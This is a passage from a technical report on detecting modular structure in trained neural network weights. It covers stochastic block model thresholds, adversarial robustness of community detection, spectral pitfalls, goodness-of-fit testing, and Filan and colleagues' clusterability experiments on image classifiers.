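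In a sparse bipartite graph, messages alternate between the two sides. If neurons on one side have d₁ edges and those on the other have d₂, two rounds of belief propagation multiply small errors by λ²√(d₁d₂), so the threshold is λ²√(d₁d₂) = 1.

Modules that continue through several layers are somewhat easier to find, because the weights on both sides of a middle-layer neuron provide evidence of its group. By Stephan and Massoulié's criterion, the threshold for a ±μ pattern in layers of 256 neurons is 1/16 for two layers and about 1/19 for three, and it approaches 1/23 for many. Analysing a whole network at once therefore lowers the threshold by at most a factor of √2 in this model, and only if the groups in each layer match those in the next.

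More complicated connection patterns can be much harder. Kawamoto and Kabashima (2016), in *Detectability thresholds of general modular graphs*, describe a pattern by a table with a 1 for each densely connected pair of groups and a 0 for every other pair. Suppose each group has r dense partners, and let e be the second-largest eigenvalue of the table in absolute value. Then belief propagation needs

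d > (r/e)²

even if there are no edges at all outside the pattern. In a graph colouring with five colours, each group connects to the four others, so r is 4, e is 1 and the threshold is 16, the same value as before. If the pattern consists of completely separate parts, e equals r and the groups are detectable as soon as d exceeds 1. The result is not rigorous and applies to belief propagation, so slower methods may be able to do better when there are many groups.

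### Unequal degrees and very large weights

Although variation in the weights makes groups harder to find, they can be easier to find when nodes vary in degree, the number of edges each one has. Radicchi and colleagues note that the threshold is higher when all nodes have the same degree than when degrees follow a Poisson distribution. An edge is more likely to lead to a node with many edges, which then passes information to more neighbours. On a tree, the d in dλ² is the average number of further edges at a node reached by following an edge, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1, where k is a node's degree.

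With a mean degree of 10, this number is 9 if all degrees are equal, 10 if they follow a Poisson distribution, and 11.5 if half the nodes have 5 edges and half have 15. The required values of λ are 0.333, 0.316 and 0.295, respectively. *Non-Backtracking Spectrum of Degree-Corrected Stochastic Block Models* (2016) covers the matrix version of this problem.

This assumes that degrees are unrelated to the groups. If one group has more edges than the other, the groups can be recovered, according to Stephan and Massoulié, if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of mean weights exceeds 1, which is always true when the mean degree is above 1. But the recovered groups may then show only which nodes have many edges.

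Something similar can happen in a dense layer. If the average size of the weights varies by 5% from one output neuron to the next, the 256 × 256 matrix of absolute weights still has an extra outlier after one subtracts its overall mean. This outlier reflects the strength of individual neurons and would appear even without modules. Modularity and the normalised Laplacian largely avoid the problem because they adjust for each node's total strength.

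Chen and Hero (2014), in *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model*, found a threshold that shows the effect of this adjustment. They study dense graphs with two groups, with edge probability p₁ within the first group and p₂ within the second. In the limit of large graphs, spectral modularity finds the groups, whatever their sizes, as long as the probability of an edge between them is below √(p₁p₂). Suppose p₁ is 0.36, p₂ is 0.16 and the probability between the groups is 0.24, exactly at the threshold. If we give each node in the first group the value 0.6 and each node in the second 0.4, the probability of an edge is the product of its two nodes' values. The nodes' degrees then fully explain the pattern, so modularity subtracts all of it, even though degree alone would distinguish the groups.

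Very large weights cause a different problem because a single one can dominate a singular value. In the smaller layer, a weight above 16σ produces an outlier whose singular vectors concentrate on just two neurons. This practically never happens with Gaussian weights. But with weights from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, the largest of the 65,536 weights is typically around 30σ. The square-root rule for the edge of the bulk then no longer describes the largest singular value. Stephan and Massoulié's theorem likewise requires the group eigenvalue to exceed both the largest weight and the bulk.

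Limiting the large weights helps when the noise is heavy-tailed. Feldman's example is Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance. Without correction, the leading singular vectors contain no information about a pattern of the usual strength. Setting every entry above a cutoff to zero makes the pattern recoverable again, and the best cutoff is about 2.03 times the scale of the distribution. Under Gaussian noise, the same step discards useful information and raises the threshold. Radicchi and colleagues suggest using logarithms or ranks to reduce the influence of large weights, but leave the testing to future work.

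### How little it takes to pass

For two large groups, the thresholds in dense layers are so low that passing them is weak evidence of how modular a layer is. In the layer with a pattern in the size of its weights, the average absolute weight is proportional to 1 + δ between paired halves and to 1 − δ elsewhere, so the normalised cut is 1 − δ. At the threshold, the cut is 0.95 for the layer of 256 neurons per side and 0.99 for the layer of 4,096, compared with 1 for a layer with no structure, so few people would call either layer modular.

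Dense graphs without weights behave the same way. Chen and Hero simulated two groups of 2,000 nodes with an edge probability of 0.25 inside each group. Their formula for infinitely large graphs gives a threshold of 0.25 for the edge probability between groups, so any difference is detectable. For graphs of this size, the condition for an outlier gives 0.236, so a relative difference of about 6% is detectable.

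The detection threshold rises with the number of groups. If a layer has q equal groups on each side, and only weights between matching groups are larger, the pattern's singular values shrink in proportion to 1/q. With 12 groups in the 256 × 256 layer, weights between matching groups have to be about 60% larger on average than the others before the groups produce outlier singular values in the matrix of absolute values. In the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, 14% is enough. Passing the threshold is therefore stronger evidence of modules when there are many groups and the layer is small.

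For a large layer, finding no outlier is more informative than finding one. If the absolute weights of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer show no outlier beyond the one from their mean, then under this model the layer has no division into two halves with δ much above 0.012, and no division into 12 equal groups with weights more than about 14% larger within groups than between them. This conclusion assumes that the noise is independent across weights and has no extreme values.

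## Block models that have been altered, and weights that follow none

The thresholds described so far assume that edges or weights are independent once the groups are fixed, but training does not produce weights that way. To find out how much the thresholds depend on this assumption, mathematicians have studied block-model graphs that an adversary alters before an algorithm is run on them.

### Helpful changes that hide the groups

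Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, prove that making two groups in a graph more distinct can make them harder to recover. They study an adversary that sees the graph and the planted partition, and may add any edges inside the groups and delete any edges between them. For every mean degree d above 1, there are values of λ with dλ² above 1 at which this adversary makes weak recovery impossible, even for an algorithm that has unlimited time and knows the adversary's rule.

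The adversary in the proof only deletes edges. It looks for nodes with exactly two neighbours, both in the opposite group. Such a node connects two members of the same group by a path of two edges, so an algorithm that follows paths gets correct information from it. The adversary deletes both edges of some of these paths.

Suppose d = 12 and λ = 0.3, so that dλ² is 1.08 and 35% of edges cross between the groups. The two neighbours of a node with two edges are in the same group with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. The second term is the probability that both edges cross between the groups, and the adversary targets these paths. If it deletes 73% of them, the two neighbours of a remaining node are equally likely to be in the same group or in different groups, so the path between them is useless as evidence. If it deleted all of them, the neighbours would be in different groups more often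 than not, which an algorithm could exploit.

The deletions also leave each path with fewer ways to continue, so the effective mean degree falls to d′, which is below d. The remaining edges carry no more information than before. If dλ² is only slightly above 1, d′λ² is below 1, and recovery is impossible by the argument about labels copied down a tree.

The shift is small when nodes have many edges. At d = 3, about 22% of nodes have exactly two edges, but at d = 12 only 0.04% do, and in a graph with hundreds of edges per neuron almost none do. Moitra and colleagues chose their adversary to keep the proof manageable, and they expect other adversaries could do more damage, for example by also adding edges.

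Some methods, such as *semidefinite programs*, can withstand any number of helpful changes. A semidefinite program replaces the group labels with vectors, which turns the search for the best partition into a problem that a computer can solve quickly. A helpful change raises the planted partition's score at least as much as that of any other solution, so the planted partition's score stays close to the highest. But Moitra and colleagues' guarantee for such a program requires dλ² above about 20,000. They did not try to keep that number small, so the real requirement is probably much lower.

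The same trade-off appears on trees. A majority vote among distant descendants can identify the root's label down to the Kesten–Stigum threshold, but an adversary that cuts edges between nodes with different labels can defeat it unless every child copies its parent's label. A safer method estimates each node's label by a majority vote of its children's estimated labels, one generation at a time. It works even if the adversary controls everything below each child whose label differs from its parent's. With three children per node, this method tolerates label changes on up to 11% of edges, compared with 21% for the majority vote among distant descendants on an unaltered tree.

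### A limited number of harmful changes

Other work allows the adversary to make any change, helpful or not, but limits the number of changes. The standard fast methods cope badly with this. In the earlier example with a = 5 and b = 1, the groups belong to the second-largest eigenvalue of the non-backtracking matrix, which is about 2. If someone connects six nodes to one another, which takes 15 edges, the matrix gets an additional eigenvalue of at least 4. The groups now belong to the third eigenvector, and a method that uses the second one fails, however large the graph is. (This example is this text's own.)

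Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust recovery for stochastic block models*, trace the weakness to the long walks that these methods count, because a small dense cluster affects a disproportionate share of them. Their algorithm for two groups works at any dλ² above 1, even after an adversary has changed a small constant fraction of the edges. It builds on Banks, Mohanty and Raghavendra's earlier test for the presence of groups, which considers only walks of a fixed length. Altered edges can affect only a small share of these walks.

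*Robust recovery for stochastic block models, simplified and generalized* (Mohanty, Raghavendra and Wu, 2024) extended the result to any fixed number of groups. Its algorithm first removes the influence of nodes with very many edges. It then combines the Bethe Hessian with counts of short non-backtracking walks, and trims the rows and columns that produce suspicious eigenvalues. This leaves a small set of patterns spread over many nodes, which real groups produce but a planted cluster of six nodes does not.

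In a harsher version, the adversary picks a small fraction of the nodes and rewrites all their edges. Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* that recovery with two groups is still possible at any dλ² above 1. The fraction they allow depends only on how far dλ² exceeds 1, not on d. Recovery is possible because the edges among the untouched nodes still form a slightly smaller block-model graph, although the algorithm doesn't know which nodes those are.

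Newer algorithms recover the groups more accurately. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (Hopkins, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly linear-time algorithm for two groups that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy at any dλ² above 1, provided the number of edges the adversary changes is a small enough fraction of n. *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for q groups that achieves essentially the best possible error rate when a small fraction of nodes is corrupted and dλ² exceeds a constant times log q. The best earlier algorithm for this problem needed dλ² to be of order q¹⁰⁰.

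These theorems guarantee that the tolerated fraction is above zero but give no practical value for it. An adversary can erase two groups completely by deleting edges inside them and adding edges between them until both kinds are equally common, which sets an upper limit on the fraction. This takes about λdn/2 changes, or a share λ of the number of edges, which is 40% when d = 10 and λ = 0.4. In a graph with 10,000 edges per node, groups at the threshold have a λ of 0.01, so changing 1% of the edges is enough to erase them.

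The robust algorithms could therefore help if a few neurons have unusual connections but the rest of the network resembles a block model. They offer no guarantee if no part of the trained network resembles one.

### Groups that dependent edges reveal

The proof that no method can find two groups below dλ² = 1 assumes independent edges. Suppose instead that every node has exactly six edges to its own group and four to the other. In an ordinary block model with the same averages, dλ² is 0.4 and the groups cannot be reliably detected, but with these exact counts an exhaustive search can detect them. A random graph with n nodes and ten edges at every node contains, on average, about e^(−0.79n) bisections in which every node has exactly six neighbours on its own side, so a graph of any reasonable size almost certainly contains none. If the search finds such a bisection, someone almost certainly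 planted it. This calculation is this text's own, and it does not show whether a fast method could find the bisection. *Recovery and Rigidity in a Regular Stochastic Block Model* (2015) studies block models with this kind of regularity.

Training could make connections depend on each other in ways that reveal groups similarly, so a Kesten–Stigum number below 1 can't rule out modules in a trained network. It shows only that differences in average connection rates would not reveal them if the connections were otherwise independent.

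### Other sources of a spectral outlier

By the theorems, a spectral outlier above the threshold reflects the groups, because nothing else in a block model could produce one. In real data, hubs are the most familiar other cause of outliers. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, warn that fitting a simple block model to a complex network can give "radically incorrect answers". They add a parameter for each node's degree, which improves the fit considerably. A single large hub is easy to recognise, because about half of the squared length of its adjacency eigenvector falls on that node.

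Smooth variation is harder to distinguish from groups. In an example constructed for this report, n nodes lie at random on a circle, and each pair is joined with probability (d/n)(1 + cos φ), where φ is the angle between them. Nearby nodes are more likely to be joined, but there are no groups. With d = 20, the non-backtracking matrix has two outliers at about 10, well beyond the noise, which extends to about √20, or 4.5. If we cut the circle along any diameter, about 70% of the edges fall within the two halves, which corresponds to a dλ² of 3.3. Held-out edges would confirm this figure because the nodes' positions influence the edges. But the halves are not distinct groups, since cutting along any other diameter would give about the same result.

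One warning sign is that the two outlier eigenvalues have nearly the same size. Another is that the nodes form a ring instead of two clumps when we plot their entries in the two eigenvectors against each other. Repeated clustering runs may also cut the ring in different places.

In a layered network, depth is a position of this kind. A network of 12 layers of 256 neurons, with connections of equal strength between all neurons in adjacent layers, has no modules in any interesting sense. Yet separating the first six layers from the last six cuts only one of the 11 sets of connections. The normalised cut is therefore 2/11, or 0.18, compared with about 1 for a random bisection, and the apparent dλ² is above 300. Comparing a network with copies whose weights have been shuffled within each layer avoids this error because the copies have the same layers.

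Training can also create outliers directly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix. One step of gradient descent on a single example changes the weight from input j to output i by an amount proportional to

gᵢ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activity of input j and gᵢ measures how a change in output i would affect the error. A matrix of such products has only one non-zero singular value. If many training steps push in similar directions, they can build up a strong pattern with only a few large singular values, called a *low-rank* pattern, whether or not the neurons form groups.

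In the layer of 256 inputs and 256 outputs from the previous section, two paired halves with μ = σ/8 produced an outlier at 40σ. A pattern of products gᵢxⱼ with the same typical size produces an outlier in the same place, even if the values of g and x follow a bell curve. The signs of the singular vectors still split the neurons into two halves, although the values have no gap at zero.

A histogram of the singular vector's entries can sometimes distinguish the two cases, because two groups produce two humps and a bell curve produces one. But noise blurs the entries, and the formulas for a large square matrix imply that the two humps merge if the pattern's strength is less than √2 times the threshold. So if an outlier is only slightly above the threshold, we can't learn much about whether there are groups, even from its singular vectors.

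Comparing a network with shuffled copies does not distinguish modules from other structure, because shuffling destroys both. It removes low-rank patterns, differences in strength between neurons, and smooth variation within a layer, and any of these could make the network differ from its shuffled copies.

### The spectra of trained weights

The outlier formulas also assume a clear boundary between noise and everything else. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, examined the weight matrices of image classifiers, including the large pre-trained networks AlexNet and Inception and smaller ones such as LeNet5. In smaller or older networks, they found a size scale that separates signal from noise, roughly as the formulas assume. In the networks that were state of the art at the time, they found heavy-tailed spectra, in which the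 large values thin out gradually, so there is no obvious point where the bulk ends and the outliers begin.

A heavy tail can arise because a few individual weights are very large or because many ordinary weights are correlated. Shuffling the weights helps distinguish these causes, since it keeps the large weights but destroys the correlations. Even if the tail comes from correlations, they may have nothing to do with modules. Martin and Mahoney also report that the patterns they found can depend strongly on training settings, so a difference between two networks' spectra may reflect only differences in training.

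Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) also use random matrices to study trained weights in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, and they later worked on the boundary between noise and information. The title of their later study of transformers, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), suggests that what lies below the largest singular values may not all be noise. A module could in principle be visible only in that part of the spectrum.

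A more basic problem with reading modules off the spectrum is that the spectrum can change while the network's function stays the same. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the function the network computes. But if the incoming weights belong to a 256 × 256 layer of pure noise, the layer's matrix now has a singular value of about 160σ, far beyond the bulk's edge at 32σ. In a graph of the whole network, the neuron's incoming edges also become 100 times stronger relative to its outgoing ones, which can change the group that a clustering algorithm puts it in. The subtitle of *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) calls this a "missing invariance". A claim about modules is more convincing if the method behind it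 finds the same groups after such rescaling, or fixes the scale of each neuron by a stated rule.

### Testing whether a block model fits

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed graph. *A goodness-of-fit test for stochastic block models* (2014) tests whether a block model with a given number of groups is adequate. The test subtracts the fitted edge probabilities from the adjacency matrix, rescales the remainder, and compares its largest singular value with the value expected from pure noise. If the singular value is too large, the fitted groups leave some of the graph's structure unexplained.

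This kind of test can expose the false groups on the circle. With d = 20, dividing the circle into two halves accounts for most of one outlying eigenvalue but none of the other. Subtracting the fitted probabilities leaves an eigenvalue of about 12, while the noise ends at about 8.9, so the test would reject the two-group model.

But a model with more groups would pass. By this text's calculation, five equal arcs leave a pattern of strength about 4.0, below the 4.5 needed to produce an outlier. With 200 edges per node instead of 20, the model needs 14 arcs to pass. The circle has no natural number of groups, and the number we find depends on how many edges we have. If the number of groups found in a trained network also grew as we added data, that would be a reason to doubt that the network has discrete modules.

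The paper on the 2014 test notes that block models can approximate any *exchangeable* random graph, meaning one whose probability doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. So even if a model with enough groups fits well, the groups may only approximate a smooth structure.

Block models can fail goodness-of-fit tests even on classic example networks. *Exact conditional goodness-of-fit tests for the mixed membership stochastic block model* (2025) tests a model that allows each person to belong partly to several groups on the Sampson network, which records relations among novices in a monastery. The test compares this network with random networks that have the same numbers of edges between groups. Because the true memberships are unknown, the test is repeated for 300 plausible assignments. The three-group model fits poorly, with a median p-value of 0.004 and p-values of 0.05 or less in 95%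 of the repetitions. Changing the number of groups does not fix the poor fit.

*Non-asymptotic goodness-of-fit tests and model selection in valued stochastic blockmodels* (2025) develops tests for weighted graphs whose edges have labels or counts. Its analysis of host-parasite networks gives different numbers of groups than earlier studies did. Applying these tests to a layer's weights would require first choosing a distribution for the weights, and a poor fit might then mean only that this choice was wrong.

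Vaca-Ramírez and Peixoto (2022) made the broadest assessment, in *Systematic assessment of the quality of fit of the stochastic block model*. They fitted block models to 275 real networks from many fields, generated new networks from each fitted model, and compared these with the original on 11 properties. They measured each difference in standard deviations, with a cut-off of 3, and also by its size regardless of how much the generated networks vary, with a cut-off of 0.05. Using both measures is sensible because in a very large network even a trivial difference can be many standard deviations.

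The block model described most of the networks accurately. It often reproduced the number of triangles too, which many researchers had assumed it couldn't do in networks with many triangles. It did worst on networks where some nodes are many steps apart and a random walk spreads slowly, as is typical of networks laid out in physical space. Deep layered networks are somewhat similar, since a path from the first layer to the last passes through every layer in between. The block model's accuracy on most other networks therefore may not extend to neural networks.

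### Describing a network and explaining it

Peixoto distinguishes between descriptive methods, which divide a network according to some useful criterion, and inferential methods, which are meant to explain how the network arose and to separate structure from randomness. Dividing the circle into two halves describes the network acceptably, because it summarises where most of the edges are, but it doesn't explain the network, because the edges depend on the angle between nodes and not on which half the nodes are in.

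No block model produced a trained network's weights, so the most we can infer about its modules is that discrete groups explain the weights better than the alternatives do. A goodness-of-fit test can't establish this alone, because a smooth model might fit just as well. Vaca (2025), in *Consistency and Quality of fit of Stochastic Block Models in Realistic Settings*, treats model checking (looking for ways a model fails) and model selection (comparing models) as complementary.

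One could make the comparison using the description length introduced earlier, by counting the bits needed to describe a single layer with a block model and with each of three rivals: a model in which neurons differ only in overall strength, one in which they have smoothly varying positions, and a low-rank pattern with no clumps. If the block model needs clearly fewer bits than all three, that would be much better evidence for discrete modules than an outlier or a high modularity score. If a rival needs fewer bits than the block model, the weights are no evidence that training produced separate parts.

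## Image classifiers clustered by their weights

In a series of papers in 2020 and 2021, Filan and colleagues made the first sustained attempt to find modules in trained networks from weights alone and to test them against chance. Others had already grouped neurons by their connections. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) fitted a probabilistic community model to each layer's links with the layers next to it, treating large positive and large negative weights as separate kinds of link. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and with random networks that had the same weights. They point out that the earlier work didn't show that trained networks were more modular than either.

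### Trained networks against shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues divide each network into 12 groups by spectral clustering. They compare the normalised cut of this division with those of 50 shuffled copies of the network, or 100 for the largest networks. A trained network passes if its cut is lower than those of all or nearly all its shuffled copies. With 50 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

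Their simplest networks are fully connected, with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. They trained these on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In a final phase they pruned most of the networks, deleting the smallest weights until 90% were gone, because pressure to save connections may make biological networks modular. Some networks also had dropout, which silences random neurons during training, or an L1 or L2 penalty on large weights.

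The table gives average cuts for some of their results. VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set. The λ columns use a conversion explained below.

| Network | Trained cut | Shuffled cut | Trained λ | Shuffled λ | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 5 of 5 |
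| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1 of 1 |
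| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.625 | 0.620 | 1 of 1 |

The result depends heavily on the training method. Fully connected networks pass reliably when trained without a weight penalty, and dropout widens the gap. Small convolutional networks mostly fail unless trained with an L2 penalty and no pruning. VGG networks on CIFAR-10 pass reliably only with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues note that pruning, unlike dropout, is not standard practice. All six ImageNet networks had lower cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

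Some of the failures are hard to interpret. In the L1 row, the shuffled copies have a cut of only 2.72, which would make them extremely modular. They probably contain small sets of neurons with almost no connections to the rest, which add very little to the cut. Filan and colleagues saw near-zero cuts of this kind in some networks trained with an L2 penalty, and retrained those networks until the cut was well above zero. A trained network with real groups can therefore fail the test because shuffling isolates small sets of neurons.

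The first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffled copies. It also included fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without dropout, one of the ten networks passed, and five had higher cuts than all their shuffled copies. With dropout, nine of ten passed. Despite its title, the paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The later figures fit that description. In the pruned network with dropout, an average of 70% of a group's connection strength leaves the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and 92% for 12 equal groups chosen at random in a dense graph.

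### Tasks made of separate parts

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusterability arises when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two narrowed digits side by side in one image. In one version of the task, the digits differ and the answer is their sum modulo 10, so a network could process each half separately before combining the results. In the control version, both digits are the same and the answer is that digit.

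On MNIST the result fits the hypothesis. The pruned networks that had to add the digits had an average cut 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the control. On Fashion-MNIST the corresponding gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the control networks had the lower cut in absolute terms. The convolutional networks received the two images in separate colour channels instead, and after pruning none of them passed the shuffle test on either version.

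Two other experiments count against the hypothesis. If different regions of a network specialised in different kinds of input, training on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines should produce a lower cut than training on either alone. The cut came out between the two: 7.96 for a mixture, compared with 8.88 for digits and 7.36 for lines. (The line images are artificial, so this may not generalise.)

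The other experiment used images of random pixels with random labels. Networks that memorised 3,000 of these were about as clusterable as networks trained on real images, and all ten trained without dropout passed the shuffle test. Networks given 60,000 random images learned nothing, and none passed. So clusterability seems to come with learning, but it can appear even when the task has no meaningful parts.

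### Converting the cut to a signal strength

To compare these cuts with the detectability threshold, we can convert them to λ. The conversion and the calculations that follow are this report's own, but they start from an interpretation of Ncut that Filan and colleagues give. If we pick one of the q groups at random, then pick one of its connections with probability proportional to the connection's strength, the probability that this connection leaves the group is Ncut/q.

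In a block model with equal groups, a connection leads back to its own group with probability λ + (1 − λ)/q. It therefore leaves with probability (1 − λ)(q − 1)/q. Setting this equal to Ncut/q gives

Ncut = (q − 1)(1 − λ), or λ = 1 − Ncut/(q − 1)

With 12 groups, λ is 1 − Ncut/11. The conversion assumes the groups have about the same total connection strength, so λ means little for the shuffled L1 networks, where tiny fragments probably dominate the score.

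Before training, the fully connected networks have cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, which correspond to an apparent λ of 0.05 to 0.07. Each neuron has 440 connections on average. If we treat these connections as ordinary edges, dλ² is between 1.3 and 2.3, so the networks appear to be above the threshold before they have learned anything.

For a pruned network, suppose every layer keeps a tenth of its weights and the remaining weights have about equal size. The network then has about 40,000 edges among 1,818 neurons, which makes d about 44. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is at λ = 1/√44, or 0.15, and the corresponding cut is

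11 × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 9.3

Neurons in the first hidden layer have far more edges than the average neuron, which makes groups slightly easier to find. Allowing for this moves the required cut to about 9.5. Variation in the weights makes groups harder to find. If the remaining weights varied as much as exponentially distributed ones, a spectral method using the raw weights would need a cut of about 8.7.

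The pruned networks are below the threshold of 9.3, at 8.88 without dropout and 8.35 with it. Their shuffled copies, which have no groups other than the layers, are also below it, at 9.18 and 9.25. On this scale, dλ² is about 1.6 and 2.6 for the trained networks and 1.2 and 1.1 for the shuffled ones, so passing the threshold can't be evidence of modules here.

One reason is the selection effect described earlier, and the other is depth. Suppose we split the network between the first and second hidden layers and then assign the neurons on each side to groups at random. If weights have the same average size in every layer, 86% of the input side's connection strength stays within that side, and 80% of the output side's does. The groups' internal shares then add up to 0.86 + 0.80 = 1.66, however many groups each side has, compared with 1 without the split. The cut is therefore q − 1.66 instead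 of q − 1.

This gives 10.34 for 12 groups, which is within the range that Filan and colleagues found in untrained networks. For four groups it gives 2.34, which is also within the range of cuts for untrained networks in the 2020 paper, 2.3 to 2.45. So most of the apparent signal before training probably reflects the order of the layers.

The same calculation may explain why none of 40 pruned networks passed the shuffle test when Filan and colleagues used only two groups, although nearly all passed with four, seven or ten. With two groups, the average cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks. Splitting the network at the boundary between the first two hidden layers gives 0.34. The two groups were probably the early and late layers, which shuffling within layers leaves unchanged.

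Depth and architecture probably matter even more in the ImageNet networks. ResNet-50 has an apparent λ of 0.625, and its shuffled copies have 0.620. The difference is tiny but clearly not chance, since it is about 60 times the standard deviation of the shuffled cuts. Inception-V3 has the lowest cut of the six, 2.91, and its shuffled copies average 2.94. Filan and colleagues attribute its low cut to its modular architecture.

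### What a lower cut than the shuffled copies establishes

The shuffle test is more informative than the threshold because the shuffled copies have the same layers, contain the same weights and go through the same search. If a trained network has a lower cut than all its shuffled copies, we can reject the hypothesis that the weights within each layer are in random order. The evidence against that hypothesis is strong for the fully connected networks without weight penalties.

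Filan and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of connections left after pruning explains the result. They shuffled only the non-zero weights of pruned networks, which kept every connection in place. These shuffled networks had lower cuts than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had left connections in clusterable positions. The trained networks had even lower cuts, so the sizes of the remaining weights also matter.

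None of this shows that a network has 12 groups, because 12 was a setting of the algorithm and pruned networks also passed with four, seven and ten. In a block model with 12 distinct groups, we would expect some sign that 12 fits better than other numbers, such as a gap after the twelfth eigenvalue or a shorter description length.

The test doesn't support any particular partition, because it compares scores, not cluster memberships. Filan and colleagues found that clustering was less stable in the ImageNet networks, and they used 100 random starts for k-means instead of the usual ten.

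A network could also pass because its weights vary smoothly or because some neurons are more strongly connected than others, and both are likely in image classifiers. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so neurons may develop weights that vary smoothly across the image. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always blank, so they may keep fewer connections after pruning than pixels in the middle. A stricter comparison would keep each neuron's total connection strength and some of the smooth variation across the image, and test whether the trained network still had a lower cut.

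In the pruned network with dropout, the apparent λ is 0.24, compared with 0.16 in the shuffled copies. Subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the true λ, because real and accidental groups compete for the same neurons. Scoring the groups on held-out weights would give a better estimate.

### Removing groups and visualising them

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such groups perform different functions. They clustered each network's neurons into 16 groups, or 32 for ImageNet models, and split each group by layer, since neurons at different depths tend to represent different things. They then compared each set of neurons with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

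Hod and colleagues first removed each set and measured the loss of accuracy. Sets found from the weights ranked among the most damaging to remove more often than chance would predict. Their summary statistic averages about 0.98 for random sets and rises when many sets rank near the top. It was 2.13 for fully connected networks on MNIST and 2.54 for VGG-16 on ImageNet.

The typical set was not always important, though. In VGG-16, removing an average set did roughly 50% more damage than removing a random one. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, it did about half as much damage as removing a random one, although the ranking statistic was still 1.50. Clustering those networks produced a few very important sets and many unimportant ones.

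Hod and colleagues then tested whether the neurons in a set respond to the same things. They generated an image that activates the whole set as strongly as possible, reasoning that a single image can do this well only if the neurons detect related features. The sets usually scored higher than random ones, but often by a small margin, such as about 9% for the weight-based sets in VGG-16.

The sets did not specialise in particular classes. Removing one usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random set did, and the generated images did not generally raise the network's confidence in one class. If the sets have functions, these are more likely to involve features that several classes share.

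The paired digits give the clearest example of groups with separate functions. In networks trained to add the two digits, almost all the groups in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and more selectively than random groups did. These groups match a division that the researchers built into the task. This is an easy case, because first-layer neurons connect directly to the pixels.

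### Groups from weights, activity and effects

Hod and colleagues also clustered the same networks by activity, connecting neurons whose responses to images were correlated. Overall, they found no clear difference between weight-based and activity-based groups on their tests, which surprised them because the weights contain no direct information about how the network responds to data. There were exceptions, such as the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, where a single image could activate the activity-based groups about twice as strongly as random groups, while the weight-based groups did at most slightly better than random ones. Similar scores also don't imply that the two methods put the same neurons together.

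*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared two ways of grouping neurons by function. "Upstream" measures treat two neurons as similar if they respond similarly to inputs, and "downstream" measures treat them as similar if changing them has similar effects on the output. In 249 small networks trained on MNIST, measures of the same type usually agreed on the groups, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common. Two neurons may therefore share a function under one type of measure but not the other.

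Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons, but it increased the modularity of their similarity graphs more than any other form of regularisation. The number of groups barely changed, while the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the network could still work when dropout silenced some of them. Lange and colleagues suggest that this duplication may also be why dropout makes weights more clusterable. If so, the largest gaps between trained and shuffled networks may partly reflect duplicated neurons.

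Hod and colleagues argued that redundancy doesn't explain all their results. They trained VGG networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates. On several measures, the groups in these networks were more important or more coherent, relative to random sets, than the groups in the regularised networks. This is evidence that duplication isn't the only cause of specialisation, but it doesn't show how much of dropout's effect on the cut comes from duplication.

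### Finding the weights for a known job

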